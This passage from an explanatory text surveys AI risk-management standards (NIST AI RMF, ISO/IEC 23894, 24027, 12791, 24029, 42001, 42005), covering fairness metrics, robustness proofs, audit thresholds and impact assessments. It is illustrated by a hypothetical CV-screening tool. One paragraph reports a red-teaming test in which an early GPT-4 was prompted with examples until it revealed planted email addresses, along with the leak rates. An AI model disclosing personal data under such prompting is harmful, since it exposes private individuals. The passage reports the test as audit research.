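In January 2023, a month before ISO/IEC 23894 appeared, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A 2020 US law had directed NIST to produce a framework. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is voluntary and not specific to any sector.

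The framework has four functions, which NIST also matches to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 in a published comparison. NIST describes the intended result of each in a sentence:

- **Govern:** the organisation has a culture of risk management.
- **Map:** it recognises the context and identifies the risks related to it.
- **Measure:** it assesses, analyses or tracks those risks.
- **Manage:** it ranks the risks and acts on them according to their projected impact.

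For the screening company, Govern would include naming the person responsible for the career-break risk and giving that person time and a budget. Map would include describing the retail jobs and working out who could lose an interview. Measure would cover the two tests, and Manage would cover the retraining and the decision to release.

Each function is divided into more detailed categories and subcategories, several of which appear in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). One, under Manage, calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. Another calls for someone to have the responsibility and the means to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Both address the final step from principle to decision, which the ethical principles of the 2010s had mostly left open. A subcategory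 under Measure calls for organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that nobody can yet measure well.

NIST also named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, summarised in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) as safety, validity and reliability, security and resilience, fairness (with harmful bias managed), privacy protection, accountability and transparency, and explainability and interpretability. The framework describes outcomes and leaves organisations to choose their own methods, so two companies can both say they follow it after doing quite different amounts of work.

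In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with 12 risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. Colorado's original AI law recognised the framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. In January 2025 the White House rescinded the executive order that had promoted the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is now revising the text. The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination by name, so it is hard to predict how much the passages most relevant to job applicants will change. NIST has also issued a preliminary draft of a separate profile on cybersecurity and AI, for use alongside the framework, according to the consulting firm KPMG.

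### How much risk is too much

The company chose the five-point and ten-point limits in the register; they did not come from ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework. If the company had set the acceptable gap at 12 points, the first version of the software would have passed, 120 people a year would have lost an interview, and the paperwork would have looked just as thorough. The main objection to guidance of this kind is that it explains how to manage a risk but not how much risk is too much.

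Some critics want better ways to score AI risks. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, complain that the NIST framework has no formal method for quantifying risk, whereas cybersecurity has long had scoring systems for software vulnerabilities. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that the hard part of an audit is turning a named risk into a test, a measured value and a grade. They illustrate this with published results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers placed email addresses in the model's input and tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed none when given no examples of such a disclosure, 51 per cent after one example, and 84 per cent after three. This is graded E on the audit firm's scale, the worst grade.

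The measurements make the problem concrete, but the grade depends on the thresholds the firm chose. The most severe band starts at 60 per cent for this kind of leak and at 30 per cent for personal data that a model has memorised in training. The limit for memorised data is stricter because the people concerned do not know they are exposed, which is a sensible reason but does not show that 30 is the right number. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a first attempt, and their firm, which sells audits, keeps most of its other thresholds private.

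Other industries do have numerical risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, a common rule is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

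Defenders of the guidance reply that the acceptable level of risk has to depend on context. The aviation figure covers one kind of machine and one kind of disaster, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. As with management system standards, no single limit would suit every organisation. Many harms from AI are also harder to count than crashes.

The reply convincingly explains why SC 42 did not set a number. It is less convincing as a reason to let the company set one, since the company earns money when the software is released and applicants bear most of the harm when it fails. Context could equally justify a limit set by a regulator, or by a panel that includes applicants. The draft European standard on AI risk management goes further than ISO/IEC 23894 by requiring providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk to health, safety and fundamental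 rights. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft does not specify the acceptable levels either.

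## 2021 to 2026: Measuring fairness, robustness and quality

A company that has decided how much risk to accept still has to find out whether its software stays within that limit. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves the choice of tests open. Since 2021, SC 42 has been addressing this with documents about how an AI system itself behaves. Such a document can supply a measure (a quantity such as the selection rate), a method for obtaining it, or a threshold for passing. The table gives the stage each document had reached in June 2026, according to ISO's list of the committee's projects.

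| Document | What it supplies | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias | Measures, for information only | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias | A method, and a duty to set thresholds | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of robustness in neural networks | Information on methods | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on proving robustness | A method | Published 2023 |
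| ISO/IEC 24029-3, on robustness statistics | Measures, methods, and a duty to set thresholds | Enquiry draft, voting closed |
| ISO/IEC 25059, on quality | Names of properties to measure | Published 2023; voting closed on a draft second edition |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, on classification performance | Measures and a method | Published 2022; successor at the enquiry stage |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing | A method | Published |
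| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, on verification and validation | A method | Second final draft, awaiting approval |

None of these documents contains a general pass mark. Fairness is the clearest case of why a committee would struggle to write one.

### Bias and fairness in ISO/IEC TR 24027

ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By this definition, all screening software is biased, because it has to treat strong applications differently from weak ones. The report therefore deals with *unwanted* bias. It uses "fairness" for the effect on people, but does not define the term because ideas of fairness differ between cultures, generations and political opinions.

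Two of its examples show how bias differs from unfairness. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. If a university rejected every candidate, it would treat all groups alike, but qualified people would call its policy unfair.

Unwanted bias can come from people's habits of thought, from data or from engineering decisions. In one of the technical report's cases, software that favours continuous service puts carers at a disadvantage when they return to work, which closely resembles the career-break risk in the screening company's register. A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data, for example by producing results with 80 per cent men from a training set with 60 per cent. Deleting applicants' sex from the data may not help, since other details can reveal it.

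The technical report then gives formulas for four fairness measures. Applied to hiring, they mean the following:

- **Demographic parity:** the software selects the same share of applicants from each group.
- **Equality of opportunity:** it selects the same share of qualified applicants from each group.
- **Predictive equality:** it selects the same share of unqualified applicants from each group.
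- **Equalised odds:** it meets both equality of opportunity and predictive equality.

Before testing, a company can decide which groups to compare, justify its measure and set the largest difference it will allow between them. The technical report calls this difference "delta" and gives no value for it. The company can also test combinations of groups, because software that treats women and ethnic minorities well on average may still treat minority women badly.

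### One screening tool and three verdicts

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply through the screening software. Group A has 500 qualified members and group B has 200. The software selects 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
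| All applicants selected | 500 | 320 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, so the software satisfies equalised odds. A qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to.

However, it fails demographic parity because it selects 32 per cent of group B and 50 per cent of group A, a ratio of 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. Such a ratio triggers closer scrutiny but does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

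The software also fails on equal precision, which is not among the four measures above and compares the share of selected applicants who are qualified in each group. An employer who interviews ten selected applicants from each group would meet about eight qualified people from group A and five from group B. Recruiters might learn to distrust recommendations for group B, which would harm the 160 qualified people among them.

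The company could try to fix the result by changing the score group B needs to be selected. The figures below are also invented, but show the usual pattern.

| Cut-off for group B | Qualified selected | Unqualified selected | Selection ratio | Precision | Qualified overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as group A | 160 | 160 | 0.64 | 50% | 20% |
| More lenient | 180 | 220 | 0.80 | 45% | 10% |
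| Stricter | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 80% | 50% |

The lenient cut-off just meets the four-fifths rule but lowers precision further. The strict one matches group A's precision but excludes half of the qualified people in group B. Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

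### The impossibility results

Better engineering would reduce these conflicts but would rarely remove them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived an equation that connects the error rates, precision and the share of qualified people in a group. Write *p* for the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* for the share of qualified applicants selected, *f* for the share of unqualified applicants selected, and *v* for precision. Among all applicants in the group, the software selects a share *pt* who are qualified and a share (1 − *p*)*f* who are not. Precision is therefore

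*v* = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but a different *p*, they must have a different *f*. In the example, if precision is 80 per cent in both groups and the software selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in each, it must select 20 per cent of the unqualified in group A but only 5 per cent in group B. The exceptions are perfect precision, where *f* is zero for everybody, and software that selects no qualified people.

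Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. When *p* differs between groups, equal error rates produce equal selection rates only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the software identifies qualified people no better than chance.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is that a score means the same thing in every group, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the applicants in each group with a score of 70 per cent are qualified. The other two are that the average score of qualified people is the same in every group, and that the average score of unqualified people is too. All three conditions can hold only if every group has the same proportion of qualified people or the predictions are perfect. They can hold approximately only if one of these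 is approximately true.

Bell and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the conflict is often smaller in practice than the theorems suggest, because a company can allow a small margin on each measure. If group B had 450 qualified members instead of 200, the same software would select 470 people from it, 77 per cent of them qualified. With a margin of five percentage points, the software would pass on selection rates, error rates and precision together. This approach works when the groups have similar numbers of qualified members, but it helps little when the numbers are 500 and 200.

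*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) makes a more radical objection, arguing that most of the statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness, so nobody needs to satisfy them all. In Hedden's example, people in two rooms each toss a coin with its true chance of heads printed on it. A forecaster who uses the printed chances as forecasts treats everybody fairly, but the error rates can differ between the rooms because the rooms contain different coins.

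The argument is persuasive for coins, whose value is marked on them, but an applicant's true ability cannot be read directly. The 500 and 200 qualified people in the example come from recruiters' grades. If recruiters undervalue group B, the error rates and the precision are wrong, and only the selection ratio remains accurate. This is a good reason to check the selection ratio even when an employer does not expect equal selection rates.

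### Whether fairness can be automated

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) studied the case law of the European Court of Justice and found that judges decide case by case whom to compare with whom, how large a disadvantage has to be, and what evidence proves it. The court has set no single number that a programmer could copy. The three scholars therefore doubted that anyone could build a system that automatically detects illegal discrimination in every setting.

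"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposed a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, that compares groups among applicants who are alike in a relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. A court could use it as a starting point and still judge the rest of the case itself.

One reply to their argument is that a company releasing software every few months can't wait for a court and needs a number beforehand. The four-fifths rule shows that a legal system can provide a rough number and still judge each case individually. This reply is compatible with their argument, because a computer can calculate a selection ratio once people have chosen the groups and the margin, but almost all the legal difficulty lies in those choices.

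Deman (2026) finds the same division in the EU AI Act, which imposes technical duties to address bias but leaves judgements about discrimination to non-discrimination law. A court could therefore find that software discriminates even if it passed its bias tests. *It’s complicated* (2025), on algorithmic fairness and the Act, recommends more specific auditing and testing methods.

### Requirements in ISO/IEC TS 12791

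The technical specification on unwanted bias is the closest SC 42 has come to such methods. It covers machine learning systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number. ISO and CEN members voted in parallel on the final draft, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), and ISO/IEC published the specification that October.

Much of the draft uses "shall". Before evaluating a system, an organisation has to decide how far the results may be wrong (the tolerances for "functional correctness") and justify these tolerances in writing. Limits on the system's outputs must be numerical. The organisation then has to test the system on data not used for training, compare the results between groups, and document why it chose its measure. If correctness differs between groups, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

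In the example, the software makes the right decision for 800 people in each group. Group A's 800 are 400 qualified and 400 unqualified people, while group B's are 160 qualified and 640 unqualified. A company that compared only correctness would find no difference between the groups. It would see the selection ratio of 0.64 only if it also measured demographic parity, which the draft allows but does not require.

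The draft has a sensible rule for missing information about groups. A company may leave sex out of its training data, but if the available data can identify which records belong to women, the company must attach that information separately for testers to use.

The organisation must also declare which stakeholders took part in setting the acceptance criteria, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. This could give applicants a voice that most other standards do not. However, the organisation selects the stakeholders, and the draft does not specify what happens if they are dissatisfied.

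The draft's technical options for treatment include collecting more representative data, changing decision thresholds and training a model to reduce both error and a measure of bias. In one technique, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and training continues until it can't. If this fully succeeds, the predictions carry no information about group membership, a condition called demographic parity. In the example, this technique would push the software towards equal selection rates and away from equal error rates. An engineer who picks it for convenience may have chosen the company's definition of fairness without any discussion.

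### Proving that a small change makes no difference

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. For example, a robust hiring system should not deny anyone an interview because of a spelling mistake or an unusual page layout in their CV.

Part 2 of the robustness series, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically instead of sampling the system's behaviour. A neural network is a model that passes numbers through layers of simple calculations. Let *f*(*x*) be its decision on an input *x*, and let ε be the largest change it should tolerate. The basic local property is

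for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

In words, no input within distance ε of *x* changes the decision. A formal analysis proves that this property holds, finds a counterexample, or is inconclusive.

A very small network shows how the third result can happen. Suppose it has one input *e*, the applicant's experience on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates 3*e* and 2*e*, subtracts the second from the first, and recommends the applicant if the difference is above 0.3. The difference equals *e*. For an applicant with *e* = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, *e* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the network always recommends this applicant.

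One family of methods, abstract interpretation, reduces computation by keeping only ranges. In its simplest form, it records that 3*e* lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and that 2*e* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but not that both depend on the same *e*. It therefore computes a range of 0 to 1 for the difference. Part of that range is below 0.3, so the analysis is inconclusive even though the property is true.

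Exact solvers track such connections, but the number of cases they may have to consider grows very quickly with network size. Katz and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is efficient on every large one. They tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools have verified some image classifiers with millions of parameters, at least for small values of ε, but large language models have billions.

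The property is also narrow. A proof for one application does not cover the next applicant's. Somebody has to choose ε and define distance, which is fairly easy for years of experience but hard for text, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Software that rejects everyone satisfies the property, so a proof of robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the decisions are good.

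### Estimating robustness with statistics

Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), forgoes proof for broader coverage. ISO/IEC closed the enquiry vote on this draft on 28 April 2026. The draft distinguishes unusual conditions within a system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For speech recognition designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it.

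The organisation has to describe the domain and the changes that the system should withstand. The screening company, for example, can measure how much accuracy drops between ordinary and difficult applications, or alter applications and count how often the decision changes. If it swaps neighbouring letters in 1,000 CVs, it does not need agreement on who is qualified, because it only compares the software's decisions before and after the swap.

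If none of the 1,000 decisions changes and the test cases are a random sample of real use, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows up to about 150 altered decisions among 50,000 applications a year. A formal proof would rule out every failure within ε of a given application, whereas the statistical result covers the whole range of applications but leaves some failures possible.

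The draft requires the company to set a threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the use case and existing good practice. If the measured drop or failure rate is below that threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect.

A limit on how far accuracy may fall can also favour the wrong system. Suppose accuracy falls from 60 to 58 per cent in one product and from 90 to 85 per cent in another. With a limit of three points, only the first counts as robust, although the second is far more accurate in both conditions. A buyer would need the accuracy figures as well as the verdict. For two other methods, based on how a network separates or bends its data, the draft advises using the results only to compare networks.

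### Quality models, performance measures and testing

ISO/IEC 25059 extends an existing model of software quality to AI. The extended model covers more than accuracy and robustness, with additions such as transparency and a person's ability to intervene. It places robustness under reliability. Payroll software is expected to produce correct results, but a note to the model's definition of functional correctness acknowledges that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

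ISO says a team can use the list to check whether its requirements are complete. For example, the screening company might notice that it has specified accuracy but not how a recruiter can override a score. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* will replace the 2023 text. A companion project on measuring these characteristics was still at an early stage in June 2026.

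Measures for accuracy already exist. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, covers precision, several error measures, tests of statistical significance and reporting. It warns in its introduction that accuracy alone can mislead. For example, if 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, software that rejects everyone is 95 per cent accurate.

The introduction also gives the example of a new model with 97.8 per cent accuracy when the best existing model has 96.2 per cent. Whether this improvement could be luck depends on the size of the test. One of the listed procedures, the McNemar test, uses only the cases on which exactly one of the models is right. With 500 test cases, the new model might be right on 14 of these and wrong on six, which could plausibly be luck. With 1,000 test cases and a split of 28 to 12, the accuracy percentages are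 the same, but luck is an unlikely explanation.

TS 4213 covers only classification, but much screening software ranks people. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), would also cover recommendation systems.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how testing as a whole is organised. Part 2 applies general software testing standards to AI. Part 3 deals with verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. The screening software could pass verification by selecting exactly 80 per cent of the applicants whom recruiters had graded as qualified, but fail validation because those grades do not predict who does the job well. Further parts are in preparation on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and on systems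 that generate text.

### Who sets the thresholds

These documents mostly cover the steps between a principle and a decision. ISO/IEC 25059 names system properties, ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 4213 provide measures, and the documents on bias treatment, robustness and testing describe how to gather evidence. The company still chooses its objective and threshold. It also largely decides what to do about a failure, although the draft of TS 12791 requires it to treat the bias risks it has identified. A specification from Danish Standards leaves even more to its readers, who have to judge which biases are unwanted.

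Researchers and auditors have proposed numbers of their own. Raza and colleagues give an AI agent the lowest safety rating if at least 20 per cent of its actions are unsafe, however well it does otherwise. Galdon Clavell and colleagues base each grade on the worst result, not the average. The rule for combining results can matter as much as the limit, including for fairness. If software overlooks 5 per cent of qualified people in each of nine groups and 45 per cent in a tenth group of the same size, the average is 9 per cent. The software would then meet a 10 per cent limit on the average but not on the worst group.

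Auditors have no special authority to decide how much unfairness applicants should bear, even though they have seen more systems than most companies have. Until a legislature or regulator sets a limit, an employer can write one into its contract.

TS 12791 makes a company's choice easier to criticise, because the company has to set the limit early and give reasons for it. This matters more where nobody else checks the work. Under the EU AI Act, the main check on risks to fundamental rights is the provider's own assessment, which is weaker oversight than external assessment, according to Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025). The company that sells the screening software may therefore choose the limit, run the test and judge the result.

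## December 2023: ISO/IEC 42001, requirements an organisation can be audited against

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves those three tasks to the company but requires it to follow a documented process, name the people responsible and keep records that an outsider can examine. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, according to iTeh Standards. Dhiman describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. A certification body can audit a company against these requirements and refuse to certify it. Companies could already say they followed ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework, but both are guidance, so no certification body could confirm or deny the claim.

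The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. The standard is for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI, so both the company that sells the screening software and an employer that uses it could adopt it. Its clause numbers, titles and much of its wording match those of ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company already certified for information security can therefore extend its document control, internal audits and management reviews to its AI work.

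### Clauses 4 to 10 and the records they produce

The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do | What it has to document |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role for each AI system, which interested parties matter and which of their requirements it will address | The scope of the management system, and the system itself |
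| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy at the top level and assign responsibilities | The AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and plan how to assess risks, treat them and assess impacts | The risk processes, the statement of applicability, the treatment plan, the objectives and the results of impact assessments |
| 7. Support | Provide money, tools, competent staff and communication | Evidence of competence |
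| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Results of every risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and evidence that processes ran as planned |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor performance, audit itself and have top management review the results | Monitoring results, the audit programme, audit results and review results |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | What went wrong, what the organisation did and whether it worked |

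The scope is worth reading first, because a company with five products can limit its management system to the division that makes one of them. "The organization" in every later clause then means that division. The company must consider its legal duties, the purpose of its AI systems and the needs of interested parties when it sets the scope, but no clause requires it to include its riskiest product.

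"Interested parties" means stakeholders, so it includes rejected applicants, but the company decides which parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. It could note that applicants want to know why the software rejected them, decide not to address this, and still meet clause 4. The company has similar freedom over the content of its AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement, but it doesn't have to mention fairness.

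Clause 6 requires a risk assessment to cover the potential consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies", whereas ISO/IEC 23894 only recommends such a broad view. Under ISO/IEC 42001, leaving the 120 lost interviews out of the assessment would be a nonconformity. The company still sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and a note lets it choose a definition of risk that suits its sector. Designated managers have to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, so an auditor can find out who decided that a remaining gap was tolerable.

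Clause 8 requires the company to repeat its risk and impact assessments at intervals it chooses, or when something significant changes. A new risk assessment is due when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but a new impact assessment only when they "are proposed to occur". If a different kind of person starts applying and the software becomes less accurate as a result, a strict reading calls for a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment, because nobody proposed the change. The difference may well be a drafting accident, and a sensible company would do both assessments.

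### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls, or measures that keep or change a risk, under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | One of them, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns about the organisation's role |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that the system uses |
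| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate the system |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report adverse impacts |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keep use of the system within its intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between supplier and customer |

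Most descriptions of the standard, including Dhiman's, count nine control objectives, one per heading. Strictly there are ten, because the life-cycle heading has two.

The controls in Annex A use "shall", but according to its introduction an organisation does not have to use all of them. A control becomes binding once the organisation decides that the control is needed. Annex B repeats the controls with "should" and adds advice on each. (The control on data preparation kept its "shall" there, almost certainly by mistake.) An organisation can depart from the advice in Annex B without giving reasons.

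After choosing how to treat its risks, the organisation must list the controls it needs, compare the list with Annex A to make sure it has not missed any, and add its own controls where Annex A is not enough. It must then explain why it included or excluded each control in a statement of applicability.

An employer that buys the screening software and trains no models can reasonably leave out the controls on design and data preparation. Other exclusions would be harder to defend, such as the screening company leaving out the control that lets outsiders report adverse impacts. The company might argue that applicants deal with employers, not software suppliers, but without this control, an applicant whose qualifications the software has misread would have no way to reach the only organisation that can fix the software.

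Three things limit this freedom. Clauses 4 to 10 apply whatever the statement contains, so a company that excluded all four controls on impacts would still have to do an impact assessment under clause 6. The law or a contract may require a particular control. And the statement has to be consistent with the risk assessment. If the company's risk register lists misread qualifications as a risk and complaints as the way to detect them, an auditor can point out that the company has excluded the complaints channel. If the company never identified the risk, the documents are consistent, and the auditor has to argue that the risk assessment was inadequate, which takes some knowledge of hiring as well as auditing.

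Customers and applicants may never see the reasoning, because the company only has to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

### One control, from principle to evidence

Suppose the screening company's AI policy states that its software should treat applicants fairly. Control A.6.1.2 requires the company to set objectives for responsible development, and the company chooses fairness as one of them. Annex B uses the same example, and advises building fairness into the system's requirements, data collection, training and testing.

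Control A.6.2.4 covers testing. It requires the company to define and document its verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. The company's procedure described here and the results below are invented. Before every release, testers measure the career-break gap and apply the limits from the risk register. The company can't release the software if the gap is above ten points, and must add controls first if it is above five. The record is a test report with the date, software version, test data and gap, signed by the head of product.

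An auditor might ask for a list of the past year's releases, pick some, and request the test report for each and the version of the procedure in force at the time.

| What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|
| A gap of three points and a signed report | Conforms |
| No report for one of the releases | Nonconformity |
| A gap of seven points, and a release without further controls | Nonconformity, because the company broke its own rule |
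| A gap of 12 points, under a limit that management had raised to 15 the year before | Conforms, unless a law or contract sets a lower limit |
| A gap of 12 points, and a limit that management raised to 15 the day after the test | Arguable: the document history would expose the change, but no clause expressly forbids it |

Even the missing report takes some care to classify, because A.6.2.4, read literally, requires the company only to define its tests. The sentence about evaluating the system against the criteria is in Annex B and uses "should". The auditor would probably rely instead on clause 8.1, which requires the company to implement its chosen controls and keep enough records to give confidence that its processes ran as planned. Control A.6.2.5, on meeting the appropriate requirements before deployment, would support the same finding.

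The company then has to look for the cause. Perhaps the team had labelled the release a minor update and assumed that the procedure covered only major ones. Under clause 10, the company would correct the error, find out whether other minor updates had skipped the test, decide whether to change the procedure, and later check that any change had worked. It also has to "deal with the consequences" where applicable, but the standard does not specify whether this means rescoring the people the untested version rejected.

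### The impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes account of the place and society in which the system operates. The organisation has to document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It can share the result with interested parties where appropriate, but does not have to.

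Dhiman describes the assessment as necessary only for systems with a high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 does not exempt other systems, although the advice in Annex B lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed. Screening software would need one in any case, since Annex B's first question is whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains little on how to carry out an impact assessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42005, covers this but contains only guidance. It was published in May 2025. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), sets out the process in detail.

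An organisation first decides when to do assessments and which systems need them. It may use a short preliminary assessment to sort its systems and reserve the full version for "high-risk" ones, as long as it documents how it defines that term. The draft also defines two kinds of use that deserve special attention. A *sensitive* use can have a significant adverse impact on people, and a *restricted* use is constrained by laws, policies or contracts. Screening job applicants is a sensitive use almost everywhere and also a restricted use in many countries.

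The assessment can cover the entire system or one component. If the screening company replaces only the part that reads CVs, it could assess that part alone, but according to a note in the draft, changing a component can alter the effect of the whole system. For example, a new part that misreads foreign diplomas would lower the final ranking of applicants who studied abroad.

The published standard separates people the system directly affects from other interested parties. Here the first group would include applicants and probably recruiters, and the second might include trade unions and job centres. The draft mentions labour representatives among those who can contribute to an assessment. It does not recommend that the company ask applicants, although its general wording on interested parties could cover control experts, users and affected groups.

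The organisation then records benefits as well as harms. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which describes the British edition, mentions a template for the assessment and a taxonomy of benefits and harms that covers fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and privacy, among other subjects. The screening company might list faster replies to applicants as a benefit, and the interviews that people with career breaks still lose as a harm. The company would also need to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable behaviour. For example, a busy recruiter might treat the ranking as a final decision.

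A change in the system's purpose, users, data, performance or legal setting is a reason to consider a new assessment, which should take place before the change. If the company wanted to sell its retail product to hospitals, it would do the assessment before signing the contract.

Somebody also has to approve the result. The draft lists setting up approvals and escalation among the responsibilities to assign, and the published standard has a separate clause on the approval process. The screening company would be wise to choose an approver whose bonus does not depend on the release date.

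### Risk to the company and impact on other people

The two assessments overlap enough to cause confusion. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the British technology trade association techUK, distinguishes them by purpose. An impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects, while a risk assessment is for planning how to reduce them. It adds that ISO/IEC 42005 compares the two by whether they deal with a system or an organisation, and by how they treat events and their likelihood.

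Another difference is that a risk assessment usually looks for something that could go wrong, while an impact assessment also covers what happens when the system works as intended. Suppose the six largest retail chains in a city all buy the same version of the screening software. An applicant it scores badly is shut out of all six. Each chain still fills its vacancies with good people, so none would have reason to enter this in a risk register, but it would be one of the main findings of an impact assessment.

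Companies have less reason to look for findings of this kind. techUK acknowledges that impact assessments are hard to tie to a commercial need, and that profit-driven firms often misunderstand and fear the subject of human rights. The "shall" in ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore valuable because it requires the assessment even when nobody in the company expects to gain from it.

Once the impact assessment is done, the company only has to "consider" the results in its risk assessment, which it could do by discussing them and changing nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process by which impacts are "identified, evaluated and addressed". The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 replaces those three verbs with "considered", which is probably closer to what an auditor can enforce.

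### A sound process and a safe system

Most criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is about the difference between having a process and getting a good result. One company might test its screening software informally, have a gap of two points between groups of applicants, and keep no records. Another might have a gap of 12 points and a limit of 15 that its managers have approved, reviewed and filed. Only the second could obtain a certificate, provided its gap is lawful, but most applicants with a career break would prefer to be screened by the first.

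Galdon Clavell and colleagues extend their point about measurement to this standard, arguing that its impact assessment assumes somebody can break "fairness" down into measurable criteria but that the text offers limited help with doing so. The clauses support this criticism. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 AI governance documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and similarly found detailed structures for risk assessment but too little guidance on putting them into practice.

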